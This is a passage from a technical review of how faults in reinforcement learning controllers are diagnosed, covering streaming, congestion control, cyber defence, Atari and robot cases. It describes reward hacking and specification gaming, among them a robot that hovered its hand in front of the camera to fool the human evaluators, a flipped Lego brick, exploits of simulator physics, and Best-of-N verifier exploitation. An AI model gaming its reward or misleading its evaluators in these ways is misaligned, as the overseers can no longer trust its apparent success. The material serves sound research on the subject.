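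High fidelity does not show that the concept names are right, either. If someone swapped the labels "increasing packet loss" and "low network utilization" after training, all of Agua's predictions would stay the same. Patel and colleagues did test whether the ratings were stable, by having the language model describe the same input repeatedly. The five strongest concepts overall reappeared in each description's top five more than 80% of the time. Chance alone would give about 31% for streaming, which has 16 concepts, and 62.5% for congestion control, which has eight, so the result is less impressive for congestion control.

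An average can also hide a rare fault. A copy with a fidelity of 0.98 may be wrong on exactly the 2% of decisions that worry an operator.

### What a perfect copy would leave open

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, raise the more basic objection that matching a controller's actions explains its neural network but not what the agent pursues, because the agent was trained to earn reward and not to take any particular action. In one of their examples, a player moves right in the same situation in two games, one that rewards catching the ball in the middle and one that rewards avoiding the ball on the left. A method based on matching actions would highlight the same parts of the picture in both games.

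In Yang and colleagues' second example, a car can avoid a collision by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15. A method that must reproduce the exact number may highlight details that affect only that number. They therefore look for the parts of the picture that the controller needs to earn the same reward, and train a second network to mask the rest. Ordinary training can't pass a correction back through the game to the mask, so they train this network by reinforcement learning as well.

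Their objection applies most strongly to explanations of single decisions. A tree fitted to the whole policy would tell the two ball players apart, since one moves towards balls and the other away from them. But even a perfect tree contains no more information about the objective than the policy does, and many rewards fit the same policy. The alternative Yang and colleagues propose does not remove this ambiguity for an auditor, because it takes the written reward as given. Applied to a controller with a faulty stall penalty, it would highlight whatever is relevant to the faulty score.

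A simplified copy can therefore suggest where to look for a fault, but deciding whether the reward caused it takes further tests, such as scoring an alternative behaviour on the written reward, changing an input or retraining. Two studies of Pensieve's unused bitrates ran some of these tests.

### Pensieve's unused bitrates

Dethise and colleagues, who found that Pensieve almost never chose 1,200 or 2,850 kbps, also measured how this affected its reward. On a simulated link with a constant speed of 1,200 kbps, the controller mixed higher and lower bitrates, so its average bitrate was close to the link's speed. They repeated the test at speeds from 300 to 4,300 kbps and compared Pensieve's average reward at each speed with the reward for streaming steadily at exactly that speed, as if every bitrate were available.

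The loss was always below 0.15 points per decision and was no larger around the two ignored bitrates than elsewhere. This fits their conjecture that training dropped those bitrates because doing without them lowers the score so little. However, a loss of 0.15 points would be about 5% of the best score at 2,850 kbps and 12.5% at 1,200 kbps.

They also suggested that the training method might penalise variety and so push the controller towards fewer actions. This explanation does not fit Pensieve well, because its training included an entropy bonus that rewards variety.

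Meng and colleagues found the same gap when they fitted their tree. They then tested Pensieve on a 3,000 kbps link, which delivers roughly 2,850 kbps of video. The best policy on that link is to request 2,850 kbps every time. Pensieve did so in only 0.4% of its decisions and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300 kbps. Three simpler algorithms settled on 2,850 kbps and scored higher.

A steady bitrate earns more under the written reward than jumping does. Over a long video, no policy can average much more than 2.85 Mbps on this link without stalling, and each jump between 1.85 and 4.3 Mbps subtracts 2.45 points. A controller that jumped once every ten chunks would lose about 0.25 points per chunk to this penalty, which a steady controller would avoid. The reward therefore does not explain the jumping. The tree did not introduce the fault either, because the original network behaves the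 same way.

That leaves training as the most likely cause. Meng and colleagues suggest that four of the six bitrates gave fairly good rewards early in training, so training kept reinforcing those four and Pensieve stopped choosing the others. They also observed that Pensieve had low confidence in its choices on the 3,000 kbps link, and suggest that its training may not have included similar conditions. The second explanation is less convincing, since Dethise and colleagues report that a large fraction of the training recordings suited the missing bitrates.

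Meng and colleagues then repaired the tree without changing the neural network or the reward. They duplicated the few examples of the missing bitrates in the tree's training data until each bitrate made up around 1% of the data, then refitted the tree. On recordings from a mobile network, the new tree scored about 1% higher than Pensieve on average and 4% higher at the 75th percentile.

The gain is small, but it shows that a better policy was available under the existing reward. Finding out why the network did not learn that policy would require retraining it with more exploration and counting the bitrates it chose.

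Another of their experiments supports the idea that training fell short. The top two layers of the tree split on the previous bitrate, so Meng and colleagues redesigned Pensieve's network to feed that input directly into the output layer. The old and new designs can represent the same policies, and both trained on the same data. The new one scored 5.1% higher on average and needed about 550,000 fewer training rounds to reach the same score.

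The streaming controllers of Jabbari and colleagues already gave looser evidence, since the version with forecasts often chose 1,200 kbps. The version without forecasts also used 2,850 kbps, and when it did, it kept that bitrate for the next chunk 62.5% of the time.

Meng and colleagues point out that an operator without the tree might have added a penalty for unbalanced bitrates to the reward and retrained for hours or days. Viewers don't care whether a service uses all six bitrates equally often, so the penalty could have introduced a reward bias, even though the original fault was in training.

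### An oscillating congestion controller

Aurora, the congestion controller that Patel and colleagues examined, had a more visible fault. Its throughput swung widely on a link whose conditions seemed stable. Aurora adjusts its rate every few milliseconds or faster, so single decisions reveal little. Patel and colleagues therefore averaged Agua's explanations over longer intervals and compared them with the throughput over time.

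Throughput was steady when "volatile network conditions" was absent. It fell sharply when "rapidly increasing latency" (growing packet delay) dominated, and recovered with "decreasing packet loss". They concluded that Aurora misinterpreted latency because its input contained too little context.

To correct this, they added average latency as an input and lengthened the controller's history from 10 steps to 15. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, from 0.0001 to 0.000075, and increased the entropy setting, which encourages varied actions. The corrected controller stayed close to the link's full capacity.

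Four settings changed at once, so the result does not show which one mattered. The slower learning rate or the extra exploration might have been enough on its own, in which case the fault was in Aurora's training rather than its inputs. Retraining with one change at a time, or with the original settings and a new random seed, would help separate these explanations. Patel and colleagues list no change to the reward, which suggests that oscillation was avoidable under the original reward.

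Aurora may also have perceived latency correctly. A sender that transmits too fast fills the queue at the slowest router, which raises the delay even if nothing else on the network changes. If it then cuts its rate too far, the queue empties and the cycle starts again. If this happened, latency really was rising each time, and the fault was that Aurora responded too strongly. Agua could not easily distinguish the two explanations because, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, it does not capture how a controller's actions affect the system it observes.

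The list of concepts also limits the diagnosis. All eight concepts for congestion control describe the state of the network rather than a goal, so Agua would have attributed the sharp cuts to "rapidly increasing latency" even if an excessive penalty on delay had caused them.

Agua was also useful for a fault caused by old training data. Gelato had trained on connections from spring 2021. By June 2024, volatile throughput and rapidly emptying buffers had become more common among Puffer's viewers. Patel and colleagues retrained Gelato only on the kinds of connection that had been too rare in the old data. This version reached a higher average score than a controller retrained on all the new data, even after that controller had trained for more than 10 million steps. Retraining on a random subset of the same size would show how much of the gain came from choosing connections by concept.

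### Mismatched time windows in a streaming controller

Jabbari and colleagues found the mismatched time spans in their forecasting version of Pensieve by using mutual information. This quantity measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a symbol s that describes an input and an action a, it is

$$\sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\,\log\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s)\,p(a)},$$

and it is zero if the two are independent. Suppose throughput is low half the time and high half the time, and the controller chooses between two bitrates. If the bitrate always matches the throughput, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it matches three times in four, the figure is about 0.19 bits.

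The controller received bandwidth (what the network could carry) and throughput (what its downloads achieved) as lists of eight numbers. The lists covered these steps, relative to the present.

| Position in list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Throughput | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The mutual information with the controller's actions peaked at positions 5 and 6 for bandwidth and at position 6 for throughput, so Jabbari and colleagues infer that the controller carried over a position from one list to the other.

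The matching positions make this a reasonable guess, but mutual information measures association. A controller's choices can be associated with an input it ignores if that input resembles one it uses. Scrambling the throughput value at position 6 would show whether the controller relies on it. Shifting the list by one place and retraining would show whether the peak follows the position or the time.

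The redesigned controller had the 9% higher bitrate reported earlier, but its reward rose by only 3.4%. The reward is bitrate quality minus penalties for stalls and quality changes, so if quality is simply the bitrate, the penalties grew too.

Suppose the original controller averaged 2 Mbps and lost 0.2 points per chunk to penalties, for a reward of 1.8. The new one would average 2.18 Mbps with a reward of 1.86, so it would lose 0.32 points to penalties, about 60% more. Before calling the repair a success, an operator would want to know whether the increase came from stalls or from quality changes. The plain forecasting version raised bitrate and reward almost equally, by 1.8% and 1.7%.

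Jabbari and colleagues kept the form of the reward and still obtained more of it, whichever part of the redesign was responsible. This indicates that the earlier controller was falling short of its objective.

### The Pong player that watched its opponent

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that trained agents had learned to place their paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, and an agent that copies the opponent plays well.

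They noticed this because their own agents, called SCoBots, make decisions in readable stages. A SCoBot turns the screen into a list of objects, then computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations alone, and VIPER converts it into a decision tree. This design is a concept bottleneck, since the policy can use only information from the named concepts. In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

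To test this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural network agents fell to the level of random play. Hiding an object is a drastic change that might confuse an agent for other reasons, so the researchers also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

Attribution maps had not revealed the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles as important to the ordinary agents, so the agents appeared to be playing sensibly.

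Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, and the points for winning did not have to change. The original reward had not favoured watching the paddle over watching the ball. Both strategies earned nearly the same in the standard game, and training never included conditions in which their results would differ. Delfosse and colleagues suspect that the paddle was the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on screen.

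The same team found a real reward fault in Kangaroo, another Atari game, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than the rescue, so the agents stayed there and punched.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, and their agents then completed the level. Completion is a good test because it is separate from the score, and the unguided agents had scored highly without ever completing the level. The corrected agents also used a reduced list of concepts, so training agents with the new reward and the full list would show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

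## Retraining under another reward: defending computer networks

When Delfosse and colleagues repaired their Kangaroo agents, they changed the list of concepts as well as the reward. A cleaner test is to change only the reward, train new controllers from scratch and check whether the behaviour changes. This gives stronger evidence than inspecting a finished controller, which seldom rules out poor training or misleading inputs as the cause. If the inputs and training method stay the same, a consistent difference between the two groups of controllers must come from the reward.

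The test needs several training runs for each reward, because two runs can differ by chance. It also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on either reward. Even then, a new reward can change behaviour either by changing which policy scores best or by changing how easily training finds a good policy. Scoring the new controllers on the old reward helps to separate these effects. If they beat the old controllers on the old reward as well, that reward did not favour the old behaviour.

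Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, ran this kind of test on controllers that defend computer networks against intruders.

### The CAGE 2 network and its reward

Their more realistic simulator reproduces CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition that *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The network belongs to a factory and has 13 machines in three zones. The user zone has five computers, the enterprise zone has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational zone has three ordinary machines and the server that the factory depends on. Firewalls force an attacker to go through the enterprise zone to reach the operational zone. The attacker starts with full control of one user computer, and the defender can never remove the attacker from that computer.

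At each step, the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the network, analyse a machine, set up a decoy service that wastes the attacker's time, remove an attacker that does not yet have full control, or restore a machine to its original state. Restoring removes even an attacker with full control, but interrupts whoever is using the machine.

The reward at each step is

$$R=-0.1\,(h-1)-s-r-10\,d,$$

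where h is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control (the 1 stands for the permanent foothold) and s is the number of servers. The value of r is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and d is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. This is a dense reward, meaning that it combines several terms and gives feedback at most steps.

### Equal penalties for unequal machines

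Bates and colleagues identify four sources of bias in this formula:

- All user computers carry the same penalty, although some are easier to break into than others. The same is true of the enterprise servers.
- The operational server costs 1 point per step, like an enterprise server, although an attacker that controls it is much closer to causing the 10-point disruption.
- The other operational machines cost 0.1, like user computers, although they are fewer steps from the operational server.
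- Restoring any machine costs 1 point, as much as ten steps with a compromised user computer.

Suppose the attacker controls two machines, each carrying a penalty of 0.1 per step, and the defender can restore one now and the other at the next step. Machine A gives access to the operational server, and machine B gives no further access. If A stays compromised for the extra step, the attacker has a 20% chance of disrupting the server.

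| | Restore A first | Restore B first |
|---|---|---|
| Two restores | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| One extra step for the machine left until last | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Subtotal | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Expected disruption (20% of 10 points) | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | −2.1 | −4.1 |

The subtotals are equal, so the penalties for compromised machines give the defender no reason to save A first. The full reward also includes the disruption penalty, so a defender that has learned to anticipate disruptions would still start with A. The equal penalties matter most when the defender has not learned this, because nothing else in the reward distinguishes the two machines.

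The penalty for restoring has a more direct effect. Leaving aside later consequences, restoring a user computer makes up for the penalty only if the computer then stays clean for ten steps, whereas an enterprise server needs to stay clean for only one. A defender trained on this reward might therefore neglect user computers and fight the attacker in the enterprise zone, one stage closer to the target.

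### Sparse rewards and a separate score

Bates and colleagues tested three sparse rewards, which give feedback only in one or two conditions. The sparse positive reward gives 1 point for each step in which no machine is compromised (presumably not counting the permanent foothold) and the attacker is confined to the user zone. The sparse negative reward deducts 1 point whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server. The third combines the two.

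The "ground truth" score used to compare the defenders is, for each step, the number of compromised machines after the attacker's move or after the defender's move, whichever is larger. An ordinary reward is based only on the state at the end of the step. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores it at once, the ordinary reward records two compromised machines, while the ground truth score records three.

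The score does not depend on the training reward, but it shares a fault with the reward under test. Both count every machine equally, so a compromised user computer adds as much to the score as the operational server. Evaluators also need the counts of each side's actions.

### What the defenders did

For each reward, Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They evaluated each defender for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The attacker knew part of the network's layout and took the shortest path to the operational server. The table gives averages per episode.

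| | Default reward | Sparse positive | Sparse combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores of user computers | 16.3 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 57.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Restores of the operational server | 11.9 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| Attacker gains full control of a user computer | 4.2 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| Attacker gains full control of an enterprise machine | 21.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Attacker gains full control of the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
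| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.56 |

The default defenders made two-thirds of their restores in the enterprise zone, as one would expect given the restore charge. Defenders trained on the sparse positive reward made 95% of their restores on user computers and kept the attacker there most of the time. They also restored machines less often, 66 times per episode compared with 86 for the default defenders, even though their reward had no charge for restoring.

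However, the default defenders allowed disruption, the attacker's final aim, only about once in 33 episodes, compared with once in four for defenders trained with the sparse positive reward. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might close this gap, or that the best way to protect the server may be to sacrifice the enterprise zone. They consider that sacrifice untenable in practice, though a factory owner who cares mainly about production might disagree.

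The combined reward explicitly penalises disruption, yet defenders trained on it allowed nine times as many disruptions as those trained on a reward with no disruption term. A change in the best policy can hardly explain that, so training probably had a large influence on these results.

### Average results, risk and stability

In the next table, lower is better. The last column averages the worst 5% of results, a standard measure of risk.

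| Reward | Compromised machines per step (95% interval) | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.41 (1.31–1.51) | 2.02 |
| Sparse positive | 1.29 (1.24–1.34) | 3.11 |
| Sparse combined | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 (2.66–2.87) | 3.64 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but it beats the default by only 0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.11. The default reward clearly has the lowest risk, so Bates and colleagues' general conclusion that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies does not hold for CAGE 2. Repeating the experiment with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, gave the same ranking on both measures.

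Results for training stability were also mixed. Rewards fluctuated less within each run under the sparse rewards, but final results varied less between runs under the default reward than under the sparse positive reward. The paper defines within-run fluctuation in the units of each reward, so the larger numbers in a dense reward could inflate it unless the researchers rescaled the curves.

The evidence for sparse rewards is much stronger in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which 2 to 50 machines form a chain. The attacker attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds. One dense reward deducted a point per compromised machine, and another also penalized the defender's actions. Averaged over all network sizes and turn orders, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward left 2.7 machines compromised and those trained on the combined sparse reward left 2.0, compared with 6.3 and 6.2 for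 the two dense rewards. The worst 5% of results followed the same pattern. With 50 machines, decoys available and the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained on each of these two sparse rewards found the best possible policy, while none of the 50 trained on dense rewards did.

### Whether the dense rewards favoured worse behaviour

The sparse positive defenders' behaviour would score far higher on both dense rewards than the behaviour learned by the defenders trained on them, so these gaps do not show that the dense rewards favoured worse behaviour. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, the sparse positive defenders earned all 100 points available per episode, which means no machine was compromised at the end of any step. That behaviour would score 0, the maximum, on the simpler dense reward, while the defenders trained on that reward averaged −493. On the dense reward with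 action charges, a defender that restored a machine at every step would lose 50 points, while the defenders trained on that reward lost 658.

In CAGE 2, the default defenders lost about 99 points per episode on their own reward, 86 of them from restoring machines at one point each. Kiely and colleagues list 17 competition entries, all of which lost fewer than 60 points against the same attacker. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, retrained the winning entry on a corrected version of the simulator, and it lost 16 points, so it can't have restored more than 16 machines. Unless the corrected simulator differs in some important way, the default reward does not make 86 restores optimal. The winning entry used a hand-written rule to choose decoys, but another entry that used a single PPO policy lost only about 17 points.

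Retraining showed that the reward, combined with this training method, affected where the defenders fought. But a default defender trained to the same standard as the competition entries might have behaved quite differently, and the study does not compare such a defender with the sparse defenders.

The 2023 study shows how strongly the size of a reward can affect learning. Bates and colleagues trained 15 new defenders with every CAGE 2 penalty divided by ten, a change that cannot alter which policy is best. When scored on the original reward, these defenders matched the baseline against the attacker that knew the network, but they lost 44 points, compared with the baseline's 17, against the attacker that explored it methodically.

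Part of the cause may be in the software. In the PPO program used for the 2026 study, a single limit on the size of each update covers both the policy and the network that predicts future reward. If the predictions are far off, correcting them uses most of the allowed update and the policy barely changes. Bates and colleagues discovered this when adding constants to the sparse positive reward changed performance. They then gave the two networks separate limits and tuned the settings. In one version of the ten-machine task, the number of defenders that found the best policy rose from 10 of 25 to all 25 with the same reward. Dense rewards also produce large totals, so the same changes might help when training with them, but the reported tests cover only the sparse positive reward and its shifted versions.

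### When a sparse reward gives enough feedback

Bates and colleagues found sparse rewards adequate when they matched the defender's goal and occurred often during training. The usual objection to sparse rewards is that a controller may rarely or never earn one by chance, and so has nothing to learn from. In this task, the network starts clean or nearly clean, so the positive reward is available from the first step. The researchers caution that other safety-critical tasks may not start so close to the goal.

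The sparse negative reward fails the second condition. As the defender improves, disruptions become rarer, so the defender gets less of the feedback it needs to improve further.

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes a case where the positive reward also fails. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the attacker can compromise a machine after the defender's turn. The network is then clean at the end of a step only if the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. Decoys let the defender block the attack in advance. The table shows the average number of compromised machines per step when the defender moves first.

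| Machines | Sparse positive, no decoys | Dense, no decoys | Sparse positive, decoys | Dense, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 1.36 | 8.42 |

Without decoys, the dense reward is better on networks of ten or more machines, because it still gives credit for limiting the damage. The sparse reward is better at every network size when decoys are available. An engineer choosing between them should therefore check how often an untrained controller would earn the sparse reward with the actions available to it.

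### Keeping everything else fixed

Changing only the reward requires knowing what it is, and the documentation may be incomplete. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a later challenge in the series, in which a team of defenders protects a larger network. The simulator deducts a point for every restore command, even one that it discards because the defender is still busy. The reward tables in the documentation omit this penalty, which accounts for 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison.

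Rice and colleagues also retrained KEEP three times with the same reward but different random seeds. The retrained defenders' average scores ranged from −317 to −190, while the published defender scored −191 in their tests. A drop of over 100 points after changing the reward and retraining once could therefore be due to chance.

*Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student project on the congestion controller Aurora, added a penalty for taking more than a fair share of a link and measured fairness separately with Jain's index. A modified sender shared the link with an unmodified one. As the penalty weight rose from 0.5 to 2, the index rose from 0.81 to 0.88, but at a weight of 5 it fell to 0.64. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the heavily penalised sender learned to grab capacity before its competitor arrived. A serious weakness is that each version was trained with only one seed. Two unmodified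 senders also scored 0.90, better than any version with the penalty.

### Radio slices and traffic lights

*PandORA* (2024) tested a reward change on an emulated mobile network with the same three services as the slicing controllers described earlier. Raising the weight on machine messages from 0.23 to 1.5 increased the median number of packets delivered for that service from 16 to 21. The broadband rate also rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.21 Mbps, and the median buffer for low-delay traffic stayed empty. Because no service got worse on these measures, the new controller probably scores higher on the old reward too, so the old weight may have been only part of the problem. Under the old weights, a controller that planned further ahead and adjusted only the division of spectrum delivered 37 packets, but its broadband rate was lower, at 3.64 Mbps.

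Rewarding the operator's goal directly is not always the best way to achieve it. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) simulated a road junction in Greater Manchester and trained its traffic lights on 12 different rewards, with the same inputs and learning algorithm. They judged each reward by the average time vehicles spent waiting in the best of ten training runs.

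| Reward | Waiting time, medium traffic (s) | Waiting time, heavy traffic (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Less waiting time | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Higher average speed | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| More vehicles through the junction | 51.2 | 55.7 |

Rewarding the controller for speed reduced waiting more than penalising it for waiting did, although average speed was the proxy reward that led Pan and colleagues' cars to block a highway ramp. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speed is easier to learn from because it describes the present moment, while waiting time depends on earlier steps that the controller may not observe. Speed also accounts for cars that crawl forward without stopping, which a waiting penalty misses. They did not test either explanation separately, for example by giving the controller each vehicle's waiting time as an input.

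## Robots and driving: recorded exploits and audits of reward functions

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues could compare 12 traffic-light rewards because they measured waiting time separately. Many accounts of robots exploiting a reward don't include a separate measurement. Some are only a sentence and a video clip in a paper about something else, so readers have to infer part of the cause or the fix.

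### A brick turned upside down

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only finished stacks, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they added rewards for partial progress.

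| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Gripper close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick stacked on the second | 1 |

The grasp condition treats any brick 3 cm above the table as held by the arm. However, the measured height depends on which point of the brick the program uses. At one stage of designing the reward, Popov and colleagues used the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, identify that point as the underside, which faces upwards after a flip. They describe a reward for height, whereas the reward table in Popov and colleagues' paper gives a fixed 0.25 for any height above the threshold.

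Popov and colleagues show the flip in a video, but they don't say who noticed it or how they repaired the reward. Measuring from a different point would be the obvious repair. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues' final stacking policy succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

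If the rest of the reward matched the table, stacking earned more than flipping even with the faulty measurement. A flipped brick could earn at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 points per attempt, while policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. The faulty reward made flipping a very easy way to earn points, and training converged on it before the policy learned to stack. Better exploration might therefore have fixed the stacking task without any change to the reward. It would not have helped if the task had been grasping alone, because a flip would then have earned as much as a proper lift.

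In another failure, the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because it would have lost the grasp reward before receiving the stacking reward. With the rewards in the table, the arm would lose 2.5 points over ten steps without the grasp reward. Each step with a finished stack would earn 0.75 more than holding the brick, making up the loss in four steps, so here too the better policy was available under the written reward.

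Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without the progress rewards. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a trained controller, so the arm often began close to a finished stack. The reward for finished stacks was then enough for the arm to learn the task within a million steps in every training run. This method avoids errors in the grasp reward, but it requires a controller or a person who can already do at least part of the task.

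### A hand in front of the camera

Instead of writing a reward by hand, engineers can train one on human judgements. In Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned a reward that predicted their choices, and a policy trained on that reward. New clips of the policy then went back to the people for comparison. The network assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

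$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}},$$

where R_A and R_B are the total learned rewards over the two clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hover its hand in the camera's line of sight, which made it appear to be holding the object. Krakovna and colleagues credit this case to the research paper, but its text doesn't mention it.

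The formula shows how a misleading view leads to a faulty reward. If people cannot tell a real grasp from a hand in front of the object, they pick each about half the time, and the network learns to reward both equally, so the policy gains nothing by making the harder movement. If a clearer view lets people pick the real grasp nine times in ten, the difference in learned reward is ln 9, or about 2.2 (ignoring the method's allowance for careless answers).

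OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The method for learning the reward stayed the same. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the change, and does not say who noticed the false grasps. The behaviour fooled the people comparing clips, so presumably somebody looked more carefully or from another angle.

Christiano and colleagues ran a controlled test of when people should give feedback. When the reward network learned only from comparisons of clips collected at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips showed too little of the game for the network to learn the whole reward. People who keep comparing clips throughout training can mark down such behaviour when it appears.

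More feedback does not help with things people can't see in the video. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. A reward learned from clips alone would not penalise strain on the motors unless it visibly affected the movement.

### Legged robots

A handwritten reward can also cause problems if it leaves out a force penalty. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) compared three rewards for a humanoid robot: the full reward, one without a term for foot height, and one without a term discouraging stumbling. With the full reward, a step took about a quarter of a second and the foot landed gently. With either term removed, the robot stepped faster, and the force of its footfalls spiked to levels that could damage the hardware. Because the comparison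 varied the reward, it is fairly direct evidence that the missing terms caused the hard landings.

*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the usual reward for four-legged robots failed on a six-legged one. Four-legged robots trained on it learn to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, but the six-legged robot learned to hop with all its legs at once. The researchers noticed this while comparing gaits and added two terms to the reward. One allows only one group of three legs to touch the ground at a time, and the other requires the robot to use both groups equally, since it could otherwise hop on three legs. The original reward evidently never specified a trot. Hopping may have scored higher for six legs, or the robot may have learned it first during training.

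Bora found another fault in the simulated humanoid that twisted its waist to the limit, and measured the effect of repairing it. When told to stand still, the robot crept forward. Its reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was exp(−v²/σ²), where v is its actual speed and σ is 0.5 m/s. This curve is almost flat near zero, so the robot still received 85% of the full reward at 0.2 m/s. Bora proves that any benefit that grows in proportion to speed, however small, makes some drift worthwhile. For example, stepping slightly forward may make it easier to balance.

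If drifting improves balance by an amount worth 1 point per m/s, the total reward at speed v is exp(−4v²) + v. For speeds up to 1 m/s, this is highest at about 0.13 m/s. Bora's fix was a penalty of 1.5 times the speed, applied only when the robot is commanded to stand still. In this example, the penalty outweighs the balance benefit at every speed above zero, so standing still is best. On the actual robot, the penalty reduced drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

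Bora replaced the missing waist penalty with a command. The robot now receives a target waist angle, which is zero half the time, and earns reward for matching it. In later training, the average error was about 0.06 radians (3° to 4°).

Changing the reward did not help with a third fault, in which the robot would not lift one leg. Bora had written a reference motion for it to imitate, and tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a stance on one leg. In the reference pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied it would have fallen over. Tilting the supporting leg by 20° reduced the offset to 2 cm. With the corrected motion, the robot kept the other foot off the ground throughout, even when Bora played the motion directly through the joints without any learned corrections.

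The training log had not shown this failure. The program made the task harder whenever the average error across joints and time was below 0.25 radians (about 14°). The lifting hip missed its target by 59°, but most joints hardly had to move, so the average stayed near 4° and the program raised the difficulty at every check. Bora recommends checking the largest error among the joints that the motion uses, and whether the foot leaves the ground.

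### Exploits of a simulator's physics

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The slide relied on an error in the simulated physics, so the same movements would probably not help a real robot. The most direct repair is to correct the simulator and train again with the same reward. The brick flip, by contrast, would probably work on a real table if the program measured height from the same wrong point.

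Krakovna and colleagues argue that both kinds of exploit come from a designer's mistaken assumption, and that real systems have similar weaknesses. For example, a controller that directs city traffic might exploit a bug in the routing software. The distinction still matters when looking for the cause of a robot's behaviour, because if the behaviour stops when only the simulated physics changes, the reward alone did not produce it.

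### Scoring a robot's actions while it works

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their rewards may also come from a model that interprets images. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, one such model signalled success before the simulated robot had fitted the nut.

A faulty score can do harm even if nobody trains on it. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied robots that generate N possible actions and carry out the one a separate verifier scores highest. They put errors into a simulated verifier and tested it on 60 cases, ten times each. As N grew, the verifier's scores for the chosen actions diverged from those an accurate verifier would have given.

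A larger N can make a robot choose bad actions more often. Suppose 5% of the candidate actions are bad ones that the verifier wrongly scores above all others. The robot then carries out a bad action whenever the candidates include one, which happens 5% of the time with one candidate, 40% with ten and 92% with 50. The policy that generates the candidates is the same in each case, so examining the policy alone would not explain the increase.

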